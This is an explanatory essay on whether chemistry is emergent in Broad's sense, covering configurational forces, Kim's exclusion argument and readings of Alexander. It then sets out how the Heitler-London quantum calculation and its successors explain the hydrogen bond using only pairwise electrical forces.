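The most serious rival explanation is that the third particle changes how the other two push on each other. Particles with inner parts can do this without any new force. The attraction among three argon atoms, for example, is not quite the sum of the attractions between the pairs, because each atom's electrons respond to both neighbours at once. Physicists can calculate the difference from the electrical forces among electrons and nuclei, so a chemist who treats argon atoms as single points may add a term like W to the energy without supposing that argon has a force of its own. The physicists must therefore look for parts inside their particles and, if they find any, work out whether the pair forces among those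 parts already give 2.10.

If the particles have no inner parts, and two of them simply push each other harder when a third is near, this explanation becomes the same claim as the one about W, with identical equations. It makes no difference to any measurement whether the trio exerts a force of its own or each particle has a latent power to push harder in a trio. The choice between these descriptions is like the choice between Broad's two descriptions of silver chloride.

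If someone derives the 0.37 from forces between smaller parts, there is no configurational force in the triangle. A failure to derive it would leave the question open, because the 0.37 may come from parts that nobody has found yet.

### Kim's exclusion argument

If such a force existed, a whole would make its own particles move differently than they would under the laws for single particles and pairs alone. This is downward causation, and many philosophers doubt that it is possible. Jaegwon Kim made the most influential argument against it in several works, including *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999). His argument resembles an objection that Stephen Pepper raised against the emergentists in 1926.

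Suppose that a woman's headache makes her reach for a tablet, and that the headache is an emergent property which arises from a certain state of her brain. The argument then goes like this:

1. Whenever her brain is in that state, she has the headache.
2. The headache can bring about her reaching for the tablet only by bringing about the movements of muscle and bone that reaching consists of. Kim's own example is a sculptor, who can make a block of marble beautiful only by giving it the right shape, colour and texture.
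3. Those movements are physical, so by the causal closure of physics they have a sufficient physical cause, presumably the state of her brain.
4. An effect that has one sufficient cause does not have another, separate one, except in rare cases such as two marksmen who hit the same man at the same moment.
5. So the state of her brain moves her arm, and the headache, if it is something different, does nothing.

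Kim thought that a property that causes nothing is hardly worth believing in, so an emergentist who accepts all the steps gives up what made emergence interesting. The remaining option is reduction, which says that the headache is nothing over and above the state of the brain.

A believer in configurational forces rejects step 3. Consider one particle in the triangle. According to the laws for single particles and pairs, the force on it is 1.73, yet it accelerates as if the force were 2.10. The pair forces are not a sufficient cause of this acceleration, so the arrangement could be causing the rest. The argument therefore leaves downward causation possible, but an emergentist who holds that wholes have new effects must deny causal closure, and physicists can investigate whether closure is true.

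Whether the believer denies closure depends on what counts as physics. McLaughlin points out that if every law of motion belongs to physics by definition, then so does the law for W, and physical causes and laws still fix every physical effect. But physics would then contain fundamental laws about particular chemical compounds or living cells, which mechanists wanted to rule out. The disagreement is therefore better put in terms of the laws that govern particles in simpler settings.

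The escape gives a power only to the arrangement, and Broad thought of an experience such as a headache as something further that accompanies an arrangement. If the arrangement of the woman's brain exerts a configurational force on her nerves, the arrangement is enough to move her arm, and the headache still plays no part. This gap matters because Kim thought the qualities of experience were the best candidates for emergence. An emergentist can close it by making the headache itself appear in the force law, or by holding that the headache and the arrangement are one thing.

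Kim also objected that the whole seems to need its parts to be in a certain condition before it can exist, while the parts need the whole before they can be in that condition. Gillett (2006) replies in *Samuel Alexander's Emergentism* that the whole and the condition of its parts go together at the same time, as a wall goes together with its bricks, so the whole does not cause that condition at an earlier or later moment. In the triangle, the particles' current positions fix the current forces on them, and those forces change where the particles will be a moment later.

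### What did the emergentists themselves write?

McLaughlin calls the view he describes an "idealized version" of the emergentists' doctrines. It ignores disagreements among them, and he does not claim that any one of them held exactly that view. He says he was tempted to present it merely as what had occurred to him while he was reading, but he insists that it is in the texts. The evidence varies a good deal from author to author.

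Mill said that a bonfire needs an arrangement of fuel, air and a spark, and also chemical action between the air and the fuel, "which is a force". He also treated the will as a physical force that certain arrangements of matter exert. McLaughlin thinks Bain was the most explicit about configurational forces. But the words he quotes from Bain concern arrangements that bring a "prime mover" into action or "release a potential force", and these would also describe a spark that sets off gunpowder, which releases stored energy without introducing any new kind of force. Mill and Bain both warned against treating forces as things in their own right, and said that to speak of a force is only to speak of how certain objects affect motion. The warning makes little difference here, since one can restate every claim about configurational forces in those terms.

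Morgan fits the description well, though he disliked the word "force". McLaughlin reads him as willing to accept chemical and vital forces as long as "force" means only a factor that changes how things move. Morgan claimed that life changes the course of physical events in a body. If he meant that the laws for lifeless matter give wrong predictions there, he believed in configurational forces.

Alexander is the hardest case. McLaughlin admits that he doesn't know how to reconcile apparently conflicting passages in Alexander. Gillett argues that McLaughlin and Kim resolved the conflict in the wrong direction, by attributing to Alexander a belief in non-physical forces that he explicitly did without.

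Some passages in Alexander clearly favour Gillett. He wrote of a mental process and the corresponding neural process that "they are not two but one", and he said that a new quality and the constellation it belongs to are "expressible without residue" in terms of the processes below. On his view, "mental energy" can mean only the energy of the material processes, so there is no soul that interferes with an energy of its own. Yet he rejected the doctrine that mental events have no effects, because it makes the mind "a species of noblesse which depends on the work of its inferiors" and because he thought it contradicted the facts. Gillett thinks Alexander's confidence came partly from the years he spent in the physiology laboratories at Oxford in the 1880s.

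A reader who accepts Kim's exclusion argument will think that Alexander could not consistently hold both views. Gillett reconciles them using the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's idea that some properties give a thing certain powers only when it also has certain other properties. For example, being knife-shaped gives a steel object of the right size the power to cut flesh, but not a wax one. Similarly, a particle might have some powers only when it belongs to a certain kind of whole. Those powers would be the particle's own, and no new force would be added, but the whole would still help determine what the particle does. The passage that best fits this reading is Alexander's statement that lower processes of type *a* can combine into processes of type *ab*, which are still *a* processes but not merely that.

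Gillett considers the objection that these are configurational forces after all. He replies that they would not be fundamental, because every power of the whole comes from powers of its particles. In the triangle, Gillett's Alexander would attribute the 0.37 to the ordinary repulsion between the particles, which is stronger in that arrangement, while McLaughlin's emergentist would say that the triangle adds a force. This is a real difference about the source of the force, but both expect the instruments to read 2.10, and both need a basic law that mentions triangles. Gillett accepts that on his reading Alexander denies the completeness of physics, also called causal closure. If scientists showed that the laws for simple systems always give the right motions, they would refute both Gillett's Alexander and McLaughlin's emergentist.

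It is less clear that Alexander denied it. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor, whose interpretation Gillett disputes, reads him as accepting that the laws of physics are complete and giving up the independent effects of higher qualities. Alexander's calculator, who predicts every movement, seems to support O'Connor. Gillett quotes a passage in which Alexander calls the idea of such a calculator absurd, but Alexander allows there that the calculator can succeed in a "limited sense", which covers predicting movements. A calculator who gets every movement right would get the 2.10 right, but Alexander's texts contain evidence both for and against his needing a special law about triangles to do so. If he would need one, Gillett can be right, and if the laws for pairs are enough, O'Connor is right.

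### Broad's commitment

McLaughlin acknowledges that Broad never wrote about configurational forces. Broad wrote about laws and what anyone could deduce from them. He regarded "force" as a middle term between the general laws of motion and the particular laws about what causes motion, so he had no reason to make it central to his account.

There is still a good argument that Broad's view commits him to configurational forces. A chemical reaction consists of movements, as when hydrogen and oxygen atoms rearrange to form water. If the forces between pairs of particles determined where every atom goes, the archangel could calculate which elements combine, and Broad said that on the emergent theory the archangel could not. So something besides the pair forces must affect where the atoms go. McLaughlin also quotes *Scientific Thought* (1923), where Broad says that the laws about the causes of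 motion must take into account "all sorts of properties of bodies beside their inertial masses", and mentions a body's chemical state. That book does not discuss emergence, so it is weaker evidence than the archangel argument.

The argument works for the movements of atoms, but a property can be emergent in Broad's sense without involving a configurational force. The smell of ammonia would be emergent for Broad even if it never moved anything. And a configurational force could exist in a world where chemistry is mechanistic by his definition. Suppose that the law k/(r₁₂r₂₃r₃₁) held for every three charged particles in nature. The archangel could learn it from a few triangles of particles in a laboratory and then use it, together with the pair forces, to work out the properties of silver chloride. Broad's definition allows this because it lets the archangel learn from simpler wholes, such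 as the laboratory triangles.

Chemistry, then, would be emergent in Broad's sense only if particular compounds had their own laws, such as the one he suggested for silver chloride. One extra law for trios would not be enough. This is a bolder claim than the existence of a configurational force, and it is easier to test. If physicists could use the forces between electrons and nuclei, which they had learned about from simpler systems, to calculate that two hydrogen atoms will bond, they would have done what Broad's archangel could not do in an emergent world. They first managed a rough calculation of this kind in 1927, two years after Broad's book appeared.

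## How does quantum mechanics explain a chemical bond?

Walter Heitler and Fritz London made that rough calculation in Zurich using only the electrical forces between electrons and nuclei. Classical physicists had the same forces but could not explain molecules with them.

### Why classical physics failed

The first obstacle is Earnshaw's theorem, which the English mathematician Samuel Earnshaw published in 1842. No arrangement of electric charges at rest is stable if only electrical forces act. If an electron sits exactly midway between two protons and drifts sideways, both protons pull it back towards the line between them. If it drifts along the line, the nearer proton pulls harder and the electron falls into it. Adding more charges doesn't help. In empty space the curvatures of the electrical potential in three perpendicular directions add up to zero, so any arrangement that holds a charge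 in place in one direction lets it escape in another.

The theorem does not apply to charges in motion, but a classical electron that circles a nucleus gives off light, loses energy and spirals inwards. In 1913 Bohr assumed that electrons on certain orbits do not radiate, and he extended his atomic model to the hydrogen molecule. The model gave a bond energy of about 2.6 electronvolts (eV; one eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). By the mid-1920s chemists' measurements had settled between about 4.3 and 4.8 eV (Doran, Roth and colleagues, 2026, *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen*).

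The other obstacle is that two hydrogen atoms bond strongly, but a third doesn't join them. Attraction isn't normally limited to one partner. In a salt crystal, each sodium ion attracts every chloride ion around it, and the crystal can grow indefinitely.

It was also hard to explain why two identical atoms attract each other. Around 1810 Berzelius conjectured that the atoms of each element carry a permanent positive or negative charge, and that opposite charges attract to form compounds. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed molecules of two identical atoms, such as H₂, but on Berzelius's theory those atoms should repel each other. The problem was still open in 1881, when Hermann von Helmholtz asked how electrical forces, which act over long distances, could produce bonds that act only over short ones. Schmidt, Ivanic and Ruedenberg (2014) tell this history in *The Physical Origin of Covalent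 Bonding*.

### The energy of a hydrogen molecule

Quantum mechanics, in the form Erwin Schrödinger gave it in 1926, describes particles by a wavefunction. For a single electron, the wavefunction assigns a number to each point in space, and the square of that number gives the probability of finding the electron near the point. Chemists picture these probabilities as a cloud that is denser where the electron is more likely to be.

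The electron's potential energy is ordinary electrical energy, averaged over the cloud. Its kinetic energy depends on how steeply the wavefunction rises and falls, so it goes up when the cloud shrinks. This is why atoms don't collapse. In atomic units, where the unit of length is the bohr (0.529 ångström, or about a twentieth of a nanometre) and the unit of energy is the hartree (27.2 eV), a hydrogen atom whose cloud has size a has the energy

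E = 1/(2a²) − 1/a

The first term is kinetic and the second is the attraction to the proton. At a = 1 the energy is ½ − 1 = −½. At a = ½ the attraction doubles but the kinetic energy quadruples, and the total is 2 − 2 = 0. At a = 2 it is ⅛ − ½ = −⅜. The atom therefore settles at a = 1, with an energy of −½ hartree, or −13.6 eV.

A hydrogen molecule has two protons, A and B, and two electrons, 1 and 2. Da Silva, Vieira and colleagues (2025), who rework the 1927 calculation in *Screening in the Heitler-London Model*, write its Hamiltonian as

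H = −½∇₁² − ½∇₂² − 1/r₁A − 1/r₁B − 1/r₂A − 1/r₂B + 1/r₁₂ + 1/R

The first two terms are the kinetic energies of the electrons. The next four are the attractions between each electron and each proton, where r₁A is the distance from electron 1 to proton A, and so on. The last two are the repulsions between the two electrons and between the two protons, which are a distance R apart. Each of these six interactions involves two particles and depends only on the distance between them. No term depends on three particles at once, as W did in the imaginary triangle, or appears only when the particles form a molecule. The Hamiltonian of any other molecule has the same kinds of term for its own electrons and nuclei. Gravity would add more pair terms, but between an electron and a proton it is about 10³⁹ times weaker than the electrical force.

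The protons' kinetic energy is missing because this Hamiltonian uses the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and moves much more slowly, so the physicist holds the protons still at some distance R, solves for the electrons, and repeats this for other distances. The result is a curve of energy against distance. If the curve has a minimum, the atoms bond. The position of the minimum gives the bond length, and its depth gives the bond energy.

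Max Born and J. Robert Oppenheimer justified this in 1927 by expanding in powers of κ, the fourth root of the ratio of electron mass to nuclear mass. *The Genesis of the Quantum Theory of the Chemical Bond* (Esposito and Naddeo 2013) explains that nuclear vibrations enter at κ² and molecular rotation at κ⁴, and that the electronic, vibrational and rotational motions separate up to κ⁴. For hydrogen, κ² is about 0.02 and κ⁴ about 0.0005.

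The method soon succeeded with the hydrogen molecule ion, where Pauli had failed. In 1927 Øyvind Burrau solved Schrödinger's equation for it numerically, with the nuclei about 2 bohr apart. He obtained an energy of −1.204 rydbergs, which agreed with experiment.

### Heitler and London's calculation

The two electrons repel each other, so nobody can solve the equation for the neutral molecule exactly on paper. Heitler and London guessed a wavefunction, starting from two separate hydrogen atoms, and calculated its average energy. If a is the wavefunction of an electron around proton A and b is the wavefunction of an electron around proton B, then the product a(1)b(2) describes electron 1 near A and electron 2 near B.

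This can't be right as it stands, because electrons are identical and nothing marks one of them as number 1. The arrangement b(1)a(2) is just as good. The probabilities must also stay the same when the electrons trade labels, which leaves two ways to combine the products:

ψ₊ = [a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2)] / √(2 + 2S²)

ψ₋ = [a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)] / √(2 − 2S²)

S is the overlap of the two clouds, the sum of a × b over all space. It is 0 when the atoms are far apart and 1 when they coincide. The square roots only make the probabilities add up to one.

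The average energies of the two wavefunctions are

E± = 2E_H + (J ± K) / (1 ± S²)

where E_H is the energy of one hydrogen atom. J and K are both averages of the same four terms of the Hamiltonian, the ones that link one atom to the other when electron 1 belongs to A and electron 2 to B:

V = 1/R + 1/r₁₂ − 1/r₁B − 1/r₂A

To get J, one weights V by a(1)² × b(2)², the probability that electron 1 is at one place in A's cloud and electron 2 at another in B's. J is therefore the classical electrical energy of two protons, each with its own cloud of charge. To get K, one weights V by a(1)b(2) × b(1)a(2), the product of the two arrangements. This weight is large only where the clouds overlap, and it has no classical counterpart. It comes from the cross term produced by squaring a sum, as in (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy.

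The energy of ψ₊ is lowest at R = 1.64 bohr. At that distance the contributions, in electronvolts, are:

| Part of V | In J | In K |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsion between the protons | +16.6 | +7.8 |
| Repulsion between the electrons | +12.8 | +7.1 |
| Attraction of each electron to the other atom's proton | −29.9 | −19.1 |
| Total | −0.5 | −4.2 |

The square of the overlap is 0.47 at this distance. The energy of ψ₊, compared with two separate atoms, is (−0.5 − 4.2)/1.47, or about −3.2 eV, so the atoms bond. The energy of ψ₋ is (−0.5 + 4.2)/0.53, or about +7 eV. The energy of ψ₋ keeps falling as the atoms move apart, so atoms in that state repel each other.

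J alone would give only a weak bond of about half an electronvolt, at a slightly greater distance. Nearly all the binding in ψ₊ comes from K. K is negative because an electron in the region of overlap is close to both protons, so the attraction outweighs the two repulsions. Midway between the protons, the charge cloud of ψ₊ is about 15 per cent denser than the combined clouds of two undisturbed atoms, while that of ψ₋ is about 41 per cent less dense.

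### Why hydrogen takes only one partner

Electrons also have spin, a built-in angular momentum that is either "up" or "down" when measured along any direction. The Pauli principle requires the complete wavefunction, spins included, to change sign when any two electrons trade places. Both ψ₊ and ψ₋ describe only the electrons' positions. ψ₊ keeps its sign under the trade, so the spin part must change sign, which means the two electrons have opposite spins. ψ₋ already changes sign, so the spin part must keep its sign, which leaves the electrons in one of three spin states that physicists loosely call parallel. The Pauli principle therefore determines which of the two energy curves is available to a given pair of electrons, but it does not itself attract them.

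When two lone hydrogen atoms meet, their electrons' spins can be opposite, and the atoms can bond. A third atom meets two electrons whose spins are already paired. Its own electron's spin is unrelated to that of either electron in the molecule, and two unrelated spins have a one in four chance of being in the opposite, bonding state and a three in four chance of being in a parallel state. In the simplest version of the theory, which ignores the overlap corrections, K then enters with a weight of ¼ − ¾ = −½. Since K is negative, this is a repulsion. With the values in the table, the K term for the third atom and the nearer electron would raise the energy by about 2.1 eV, while J would lower it by only 0.5 eV. *Pauli exclusion as a necessary condition* (2026) makes the same connection for the reaction in which a hydrogen atom takes an atom from H₂, and treats Pauli exclusion as necessary for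 the energy barrier the reactants must cross.

The same reasoning explains why two helium atoms in their ordinary states form no chemical bond. The two electrons in each atom have already paired their spins, so each of the four interactions between an electron of one atom and an electron of the other carries the weight −½. Heitler and London obtained this result alongside the one for hydrogen. Linus Pauling found the contrast between hydrogen and helium especially significant because it is typically chemical, and in *The shared-electron chemical bond* (1928) he named the Pauli principle as one of two factors mainly responsible for valence. The other was "resonance", his name for the effect of combining the two arrangements.

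London then generalised the result. An atom's valence, the number of bonds it can form, is the number of its electrons whose spins are unpaired. From this he derived that inert gases form no bonds, fluorine forms one, nitrogen one or three, oxygen none or two, and sulphur none, two, four or six. This gave a physical reason for the numbers Langmuir had reached by counting electrons, but not the strength of the bonds. The energies were still far too hard to calculate for anything larger than hydrogen and helium.

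### From two-thirds of the bond to a part in a billion

Heitler and London's curve gave a bond energy of about 2.2 eV, less than half the measured depth of the minimum, 4.75 eV. They could only put a limit on one of the integrals in K, the one for the repulsion between the electrons. Yoshikatsu Sugiura evaluated that integral later in 1927, and with it the same wavefunction gives 3.16 eV, as in the sum above. The calculated bond length of 1.64 bohr is about 17 per cent greater than the measured 1.40.

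The shortfall could have come from a force missing from the Hamiltonian, or from the guessed wavefunction, since two unaltered atomic clouds are a crude picture of a molecule. These explanations can be tested because, by the variation principle, the average energy of any permitted trial wavefunction is never lower than the true lowest energy of the Hamiltonian. So if the Hamiltonian is complete, better wavefunctions should raise the calculated bond strength toward 4.75 eV without passing it. If a force were missing, the calculated strength would level off at the wrong value or overshoot.

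All the calculations below use the Hamiltonian written out earlier:

| Year and calculation | What the wavefunction allows | Bond energy (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927, Heitler and London's function, fully evaluated | two unaltered atomic clouds | 3.16 |
| 1928, Wang | the clouds may shrink | 3.76 |
| 1933, Weinbaum | both electrons may also be on one atom | 4.00 |
| 1933, James and Coolidge | the electrons may avoid each other | 4.72 |
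| 1960, Kołos and Roothaan | as in 1933, in much finer detail | 4.75 |
| Measured | | 4.75 |

None of these improvements adds a force. S. C. Wang let the clouds contract by about a seventh. Weinbaum (1933) mixed in arrangements with both electrons around the same proton, and found that the original arrangement still had 3.9 times the weight of the new one. Hubert James and Albert Coolidge made the wavefunction depend directly on the distance between the electrons and came within about 0.03 eV of the measured value. Their calculation also convinced spectroscopists. Nuclei vibrate even in the lowest state, so pulling the molecule apart takes about 0.27 eV less than the depth of the energy minimum. James and Coolidge allowed for this and obtained 36,104 reciprocal centimetres (a unit of energy, about 8,066 to the electronvolt), with an uncertainty of 105. Hans Beutler soon afterwards measured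 36,116, with an uncertainty of 6.

In the 1960s theory and experiment briefly disagreed. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz added the small effects of relativity and obtained 36,117.4, but the best measurement, by Gerhard Herzberg and A. Monfils, was 36,113.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3. A missing force would produce this kind of gap. But when spectroscopists measured again with a better instrument, the new value agreed with the theory, which showed that the error had been in the earlier measurement.

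The current measurement, by Doran and colleagues, comes from an indirect route that avoids having to detect the exact point at which the molecule comes apart. They measured the energy needed to remove an electron from H₂, added the energy needed to split the remaining ion, and subtracted the energy needed to remove the electron from a hydrogen atom:

124,417.4912 + 21,379.3502 − 109,678.7717 = 36,118.0697

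The measurement's uncertainty is about one part in six billion. The best calculation's uncertainty is about four times larger, and the measured value lies within it, near the upper edge. Theory and experiment therefore agree to better than one part in a billion.

Besides the eight terms above, the calculation behind this comparison includes relativity, the finite size of the proton, and corrections from quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of charges and light. These additions come from the general physics of charged particles, which physicists also test on single atoms. The calculation also allows for the protons' motion. *Nonadiabatic QED Correction to the Dissociation Energy of the Hydrogen Molecule* (2018) evaluated the electrodynamic part without expanding in the ratio of electron to proton mass, which removed one of the last places where the Born-Oppenheimer approximation affected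 the result.

Mathematical physicists also wanted a rigorous proof that quantum mechanics makes H₂ stable. Richard (2026), in *Stability of the Hydrogen Molecule and Related Issues*, describes a collaboration that began in the early 1990s and produced what he calls the first such proof.

Hydrogen is the most favourable case, and calculations for larger molecules don't come close to this precision. Schmidt and colleagues report that wave mechanics yields bonding in every molecule for which anyone has made a sufficiently accurate calculation. A sceptic might object that a calculation that missed a known bond would be counted as insufficiently accurate. The variation principle partly answers this objection. When two trial wavefunctions for the same molecule give different energies, the lower energy is closer to the true one, whether or not that wavefunction shows a bond.

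### Exchange is not a force

Physicists call K the exchange energy, and in the early years many of them attributed the covalent bond to "exchange forces". Heitler and London themselves wrote of electrons trading places between the atoms. An exchange force might seem to be a configurational force, one that appears only when two atoms come together.

The Hamiltonian contains no exchange term. As the table of contributions shows, K consists of the same repulsions and attractions as J, with different weights that come from the wavefunction. Without the electrical terms, K would be zero. The electrons in a stable molecule don't go back and forth either, because the state has a fixed energy and nothing observable about it changes over time. The hydrogen molecule ion has only one electron, so there is no other for it to trade places with, yet its bond is about 2.8 eV strong. That bond also gets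 its strength from a cross term between two arrangements, here the electron around one proton and the electron around the other.

It is easy to see why the term caught on if a chemist treats whole atoms as the basic units. The force between two hydrogen atoms then depends on their spins and on whether one of them already has a partner, and no fixed law for pairs of atoms covers that. Similarly, the total attraction among the three argon atoms isn't quite the sum of the attractions between pairs, and one has to look at the electrons inside to explain the difference. If the two hydrogen atoms are instead treated as four charged particles, the same pair law applies throughout.

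### The pull on a nucleus

There is another way to see that the bond is electrical, which is to ask what pulls on each nucleus. Hans Hellmann in 1937 and Richard Feynman in 1939 gave the best-known answer, after others had derived the underlying relation. Suppose the Hamiltonian depends on some quantity λ, such as the position of a nucleus. The Hellmann-Feynman theorem is that

dE/dλ = the average of ∂H/∂λ over the wavefunction

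Changing λ also changes the wavefunction, but small changes to the true wavefunction don't affect the average energy to first order.

Now let λ be the position of nucleus A. The only terms of the Hamiltonian that mention it are A's repulsion from the other nuclei and its attraction to the electrons. The force on A is therefore

F_A = Z_A [ Σ_B Z_B (R_A − R_B)/|R_A − R_B|³ − ∫ ρ(r)(R_A − r)/|R_A − r|³ d³r ]

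where Z is the charge of a nucleus, R its position, and ρ(r) the density of the electron cloud at the point r. The formula is Coulomb's law, with the ordinary vector sum over the other nuclei and over every bit of the cloud. Feynman (1939), in *Forces in Molecules*, described it as "just the classical electrostatic force". It applies within the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, where the nuclei have definite positions. It also needs the exact wavefunction, or a suitably optimised one, and a rough guess such as Heitler and London's can give the wrong force. Two theorists, Charles Coulson and R. P. Bell, argued in 1945 that the theorem was invalid, but in 1951 Berlin showed that the mistake was in their argument.

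In a hydrogen molecule, the two protons, A and B, are a measured 1.40 bohr apart, and B repels A with a force of 1/1.40² = 0.51 atomic units. If each atom kept its own spherical electron cloud, A's cloud would exert no net force on A because it would surround A evenly. By the shell theorem, only the part of B's cloud within 1.40 bohr of B, about 53 per cent, would pull on A. That pull would be 0.27, leaving a net repulsion of 0.24. But the molecule is in equilibrium at this distance, so the net force on A is zero. The missing 0.24 must come from a shift of the clouds towards the region between the protons, where electrons pull both protons inwards.

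Quantum mechanics is what puts the extra charge there. Once it is there, classical electrostatics explains why the nuclei stay together.

### Does kinetic or potential energy drive the bond?

Chemists agree about the total energy of the hydrogen molecule, but they have argued since the 1930s about whether the bond comes from a change in kinetic or potential energy. In 1933 the physicist John Slater attributed it to a fall in potential energy due to the electron charge between the nuclei. The virial theorem seemed to support him. It implies that when a molecule forms and settles at its equilibrium distance, kinetic energy rises by exactly the strength of the bond, while potential energy falls by twice as much. In hydrogen the kinetic energy rises by 4.75 eV and the potential energy falls by 9.5 eV. Hellmann thought the bond came from a fall in kinetic energy, because an electron has more room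 in a molecule than in an atom, and more room means less kinetic energy. He couldn't reconcile this with the virial theorem.

In the 1960s Klaus Ruedenberg argued that the virial theorem does not settle why energy falls when a bond forms. Schmidt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary versions of the hydrogen atom, one with twice the nuclear charge and one with an electron of four times the mass. Both have a kinetic energy of 2 hartrees, a potential energy of −4 and a total of −2, compared with ½, −1 and −½ for ordinary hydrogen. In the first, the nucleus pulls harder. In the second, the nucleus pulls as it does in ordinary hydrogen, but the heavier electron resists compression less. Since the final energies are identical, one can't tell from them which change lowered the energy, and one has to look at how the bond forms.

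Heitler and London's wavefunction lets the electron clouds merge but not shrink, so it describes a halfway stage. By da Silva and colleagues' formulas, at 1.64 bohr its kinetic energy is 4.42 eV lower than that of two separate atoms and its potential energy is 1.26 eV higher. Hellmann is right at this stage, because the fall in kinetic energy accounts for the whole bond of 3.16 eV. Wang then let the clouds shrink, and his wavefunction satisfies the virial theorem, so its kinetic energy must be 3.76 eV above that of the separate atoms and its potential energy 7.52 eV below. On Ruedenberg's account, the electrons gain room by spreading over both atoms, which allows the nuclei to pull the clouds in more tightly. Schmidt and colleagues extended the analysis to B₂, C₂, N₂, O₂ and F₂, and concluded that a fall in kinetic energy drives the bond in every case.

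Levine and Head-Gordon (2020) disagree in *Clarifying the quantum mechanical origin of the covalent chemical bond*. They calculated how the kinetic energy changes when two fragments first meet, and found that hydrogen is unusual. In bonds between heavier atoms, including F–F and the carbon–carbon bond in ethane, the kinetic energy often rises at that point. They attribute the rise to Pauli repulsion between the bonding electrons and the atoms' inner electrons, which hydrogen lacks. In their view, the common cause of covalent bonds is the interference between arrangements that appears in the cross term.

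The two groups reach opposite conclusions about the same molecule, F₂, so their disagreement can't come only from describing different kinds of bond. Part of it must come from how each group divides bond formation into steps. These steps are theoretical devices. Nobody can stop a real reaction after the electron clouds have merged but before they shrink, so measuring the finished molecule can't decide between the two divisions. *Impact of the Heitler–London hydrogen molecule paper on chemistry*, a review written for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1927 paper, had already preferred to explain bonding by the Hellmann-Feynman theorem, with the charge between the nuclei holding them together. *The Great Chicken-and-Egg of Chemistry* (2026) warns against treating such energy terms as separate causes, because they describe features of a state that the wavefunction has already determined.

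The outcome of this dispute doesn't affect the question of configurational forces, because both groups start from the same Hamiltonian and neither proposes adding a force to it.

### The same forces, combined by a new rule

Heitler and London kept the pair forces of classical physics but not its way of describing a whole system. In classical mechanics, the state of two electrons consists of the position and velocity of each, and the vector rule gives the total force on each. In quantum mechanics, the energy terms still add up pair by pair, but the two electrons share one wavefunction, which in general is not a product of a function of electron 1 and a function of electron 2. Neither ψ₊ nor ψ₋ is such a product.

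A joint wavefunction contains much more information than two separate ones. If a physicist records each electron's wavefunction at 1,000 points in space, two separate wavefunctions take 2,000 numbers. A joint wavefunction needs a number for every pair of points, which makes a million. For the ten electrons of a water molecule, the figure is 10³⁰. This is why London could explain oxygen's two bonds long before anyone could calculate their strength.

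Particles are entangled when they cannot be fully described one by one. Mapping Ignorance's *Chemical bonding as quantum entanglement* reports a recent proposal to describe covalent bonds in terms of entanglement. In the hydrogen molecule, for example, each electron's spin is as likely to be up as down, but the two spins are always opposite. Complete descriptions of each electron on its own would include only the first fact, because the second is about the pair.

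The rule that produces this fact also governs the two electrons of a single helium atom. Physicists used it to work out helium's spectrum in 1926, a year before Heitler and London applied it to a bond.

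## Does that explanation refute the emergentists on chemistry?

McLaughlin's 1992 essay says that it does. His argument comes to four steps:

1. If chemical compounds are emergent in the British sense, some arrangements of atoms exert fundamental forces that their particles do not exert singly or in pairs.
2. The properties of electrons and nuclei, and the electrical forces between them, explain chemical bonding.
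3. If they explain it fully, nobody has a reason to believe in further, specifically chemical forces.
4. So there are no fundamental chemical forces, and the emergentists were wrong about chemistry.

Because of step 3, this is an argument from evidence, not a proof. Calculations that leave a configurational term out of the Hamiltonian succeed, which is a reason to think that the term is zero. *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* separates this thesis from McLaughlin's historical claim that scientific advances caused the movement's decline. The argument could be sound even if the movement declined for other reasons.

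### From deduction to force

Broad wrote about what anyone could deduce, while step 1 is about forces. McLaughlin (2024) partly connects the two in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, which discusses a book by the philosopher Jessica Wilson. He says that anyone who believes in strong emergence should treat the laws linking emergent properties to their physical bases as fundamental, meaning that they don't hold because of other laws and conditions. Broad's description of the silver chloride law as "unique and ultimate" means much the same.

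But a fundamental law need not involve a force. As McLaughlin also points out, such a law could link a property to its physical base even if the property had no effects. Step 1 therefore doesn't cover smells, only properties that consist in how things move. These include most of what a chemist wants to know about a compound, such as what it reacts with, whether heat breaks it up and how much of it dissolves.

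### Does a chemist still need a sample?

Broad wrote that, to know the properties of silver chloride, "it is absolutely necessary to study samples of that particular compound". As a general claim about compounds, this was too strong even before quantum mechanics. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict an undiscovered element between silicon and tin, whose chloride would be a liquid that boils somewhat below 100 °C. Clemens Winkler discovered the element, germanium, in 1886, and its chloride boils at about 86 °C. The chlorides of silicon and tin boil at about 58 and 114 °C, so averaging the two gives the right answer.

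Broad's definition of emergence lets a predictor use knowledge of other compounds, so by that definition the boiling point of germanium chloride is not emergent. He could have counted it among the separate regularities he granted to chemists, for which no general law was known.

The Hamiltonian is such a general law, and anyone can put the values for silver and chlorine into it. Their nuclei have charges of 47 and 17, the atoms have 64 electrons between them, and the terms are of the same kinds as in hydrogen. For hydrogen, physicists calculated the strength of the bond from the Hamiltonian. The measured quantities they put in were constants such as the electron's mass and charge, which they can obtain without handling a hydrogen molecule. Broad signed his preface in January 1925, a year before Schrödinger published his equation, so he could not have known that this would be possible.

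Broad accepted that even if mechanism is true, chemists have to observe enough of an element's behaviour to infer its atomic structure, because nobody can see that structure directly. After that, he said, they should be able to deduce the element's other properties "without further appeal to observation". If chemistry is emergent, they could not deduce the remaining properties from the observed ones. So it matters which measurements go into a calculation, and whether they include the property it is supposed to predict.

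### Dirac's remark

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists completely knew the laws underlying "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry". The only difficulty, he said, was that applying them exactly leads to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* quotes the remark to illustrate the view that chemistry is subordinate to physics.

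Broad had dealt with that difficulty four years earlier. He called the mathematical obstacles a "trivial qualification" and assumed that his archangel could do the calculations. By his definition, chemistry is mechanistic if Dirac's equations are correct, whether or not anyone can solve them.

By the same count that gave 10³⁰ numbers for a water molecule, the wavefunction of the 64 electrons in one silver atom and one chlorine atom takes 10¹⁹² numbers. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer will ever store that wavefunction, and in practice chemists have to approximate it.

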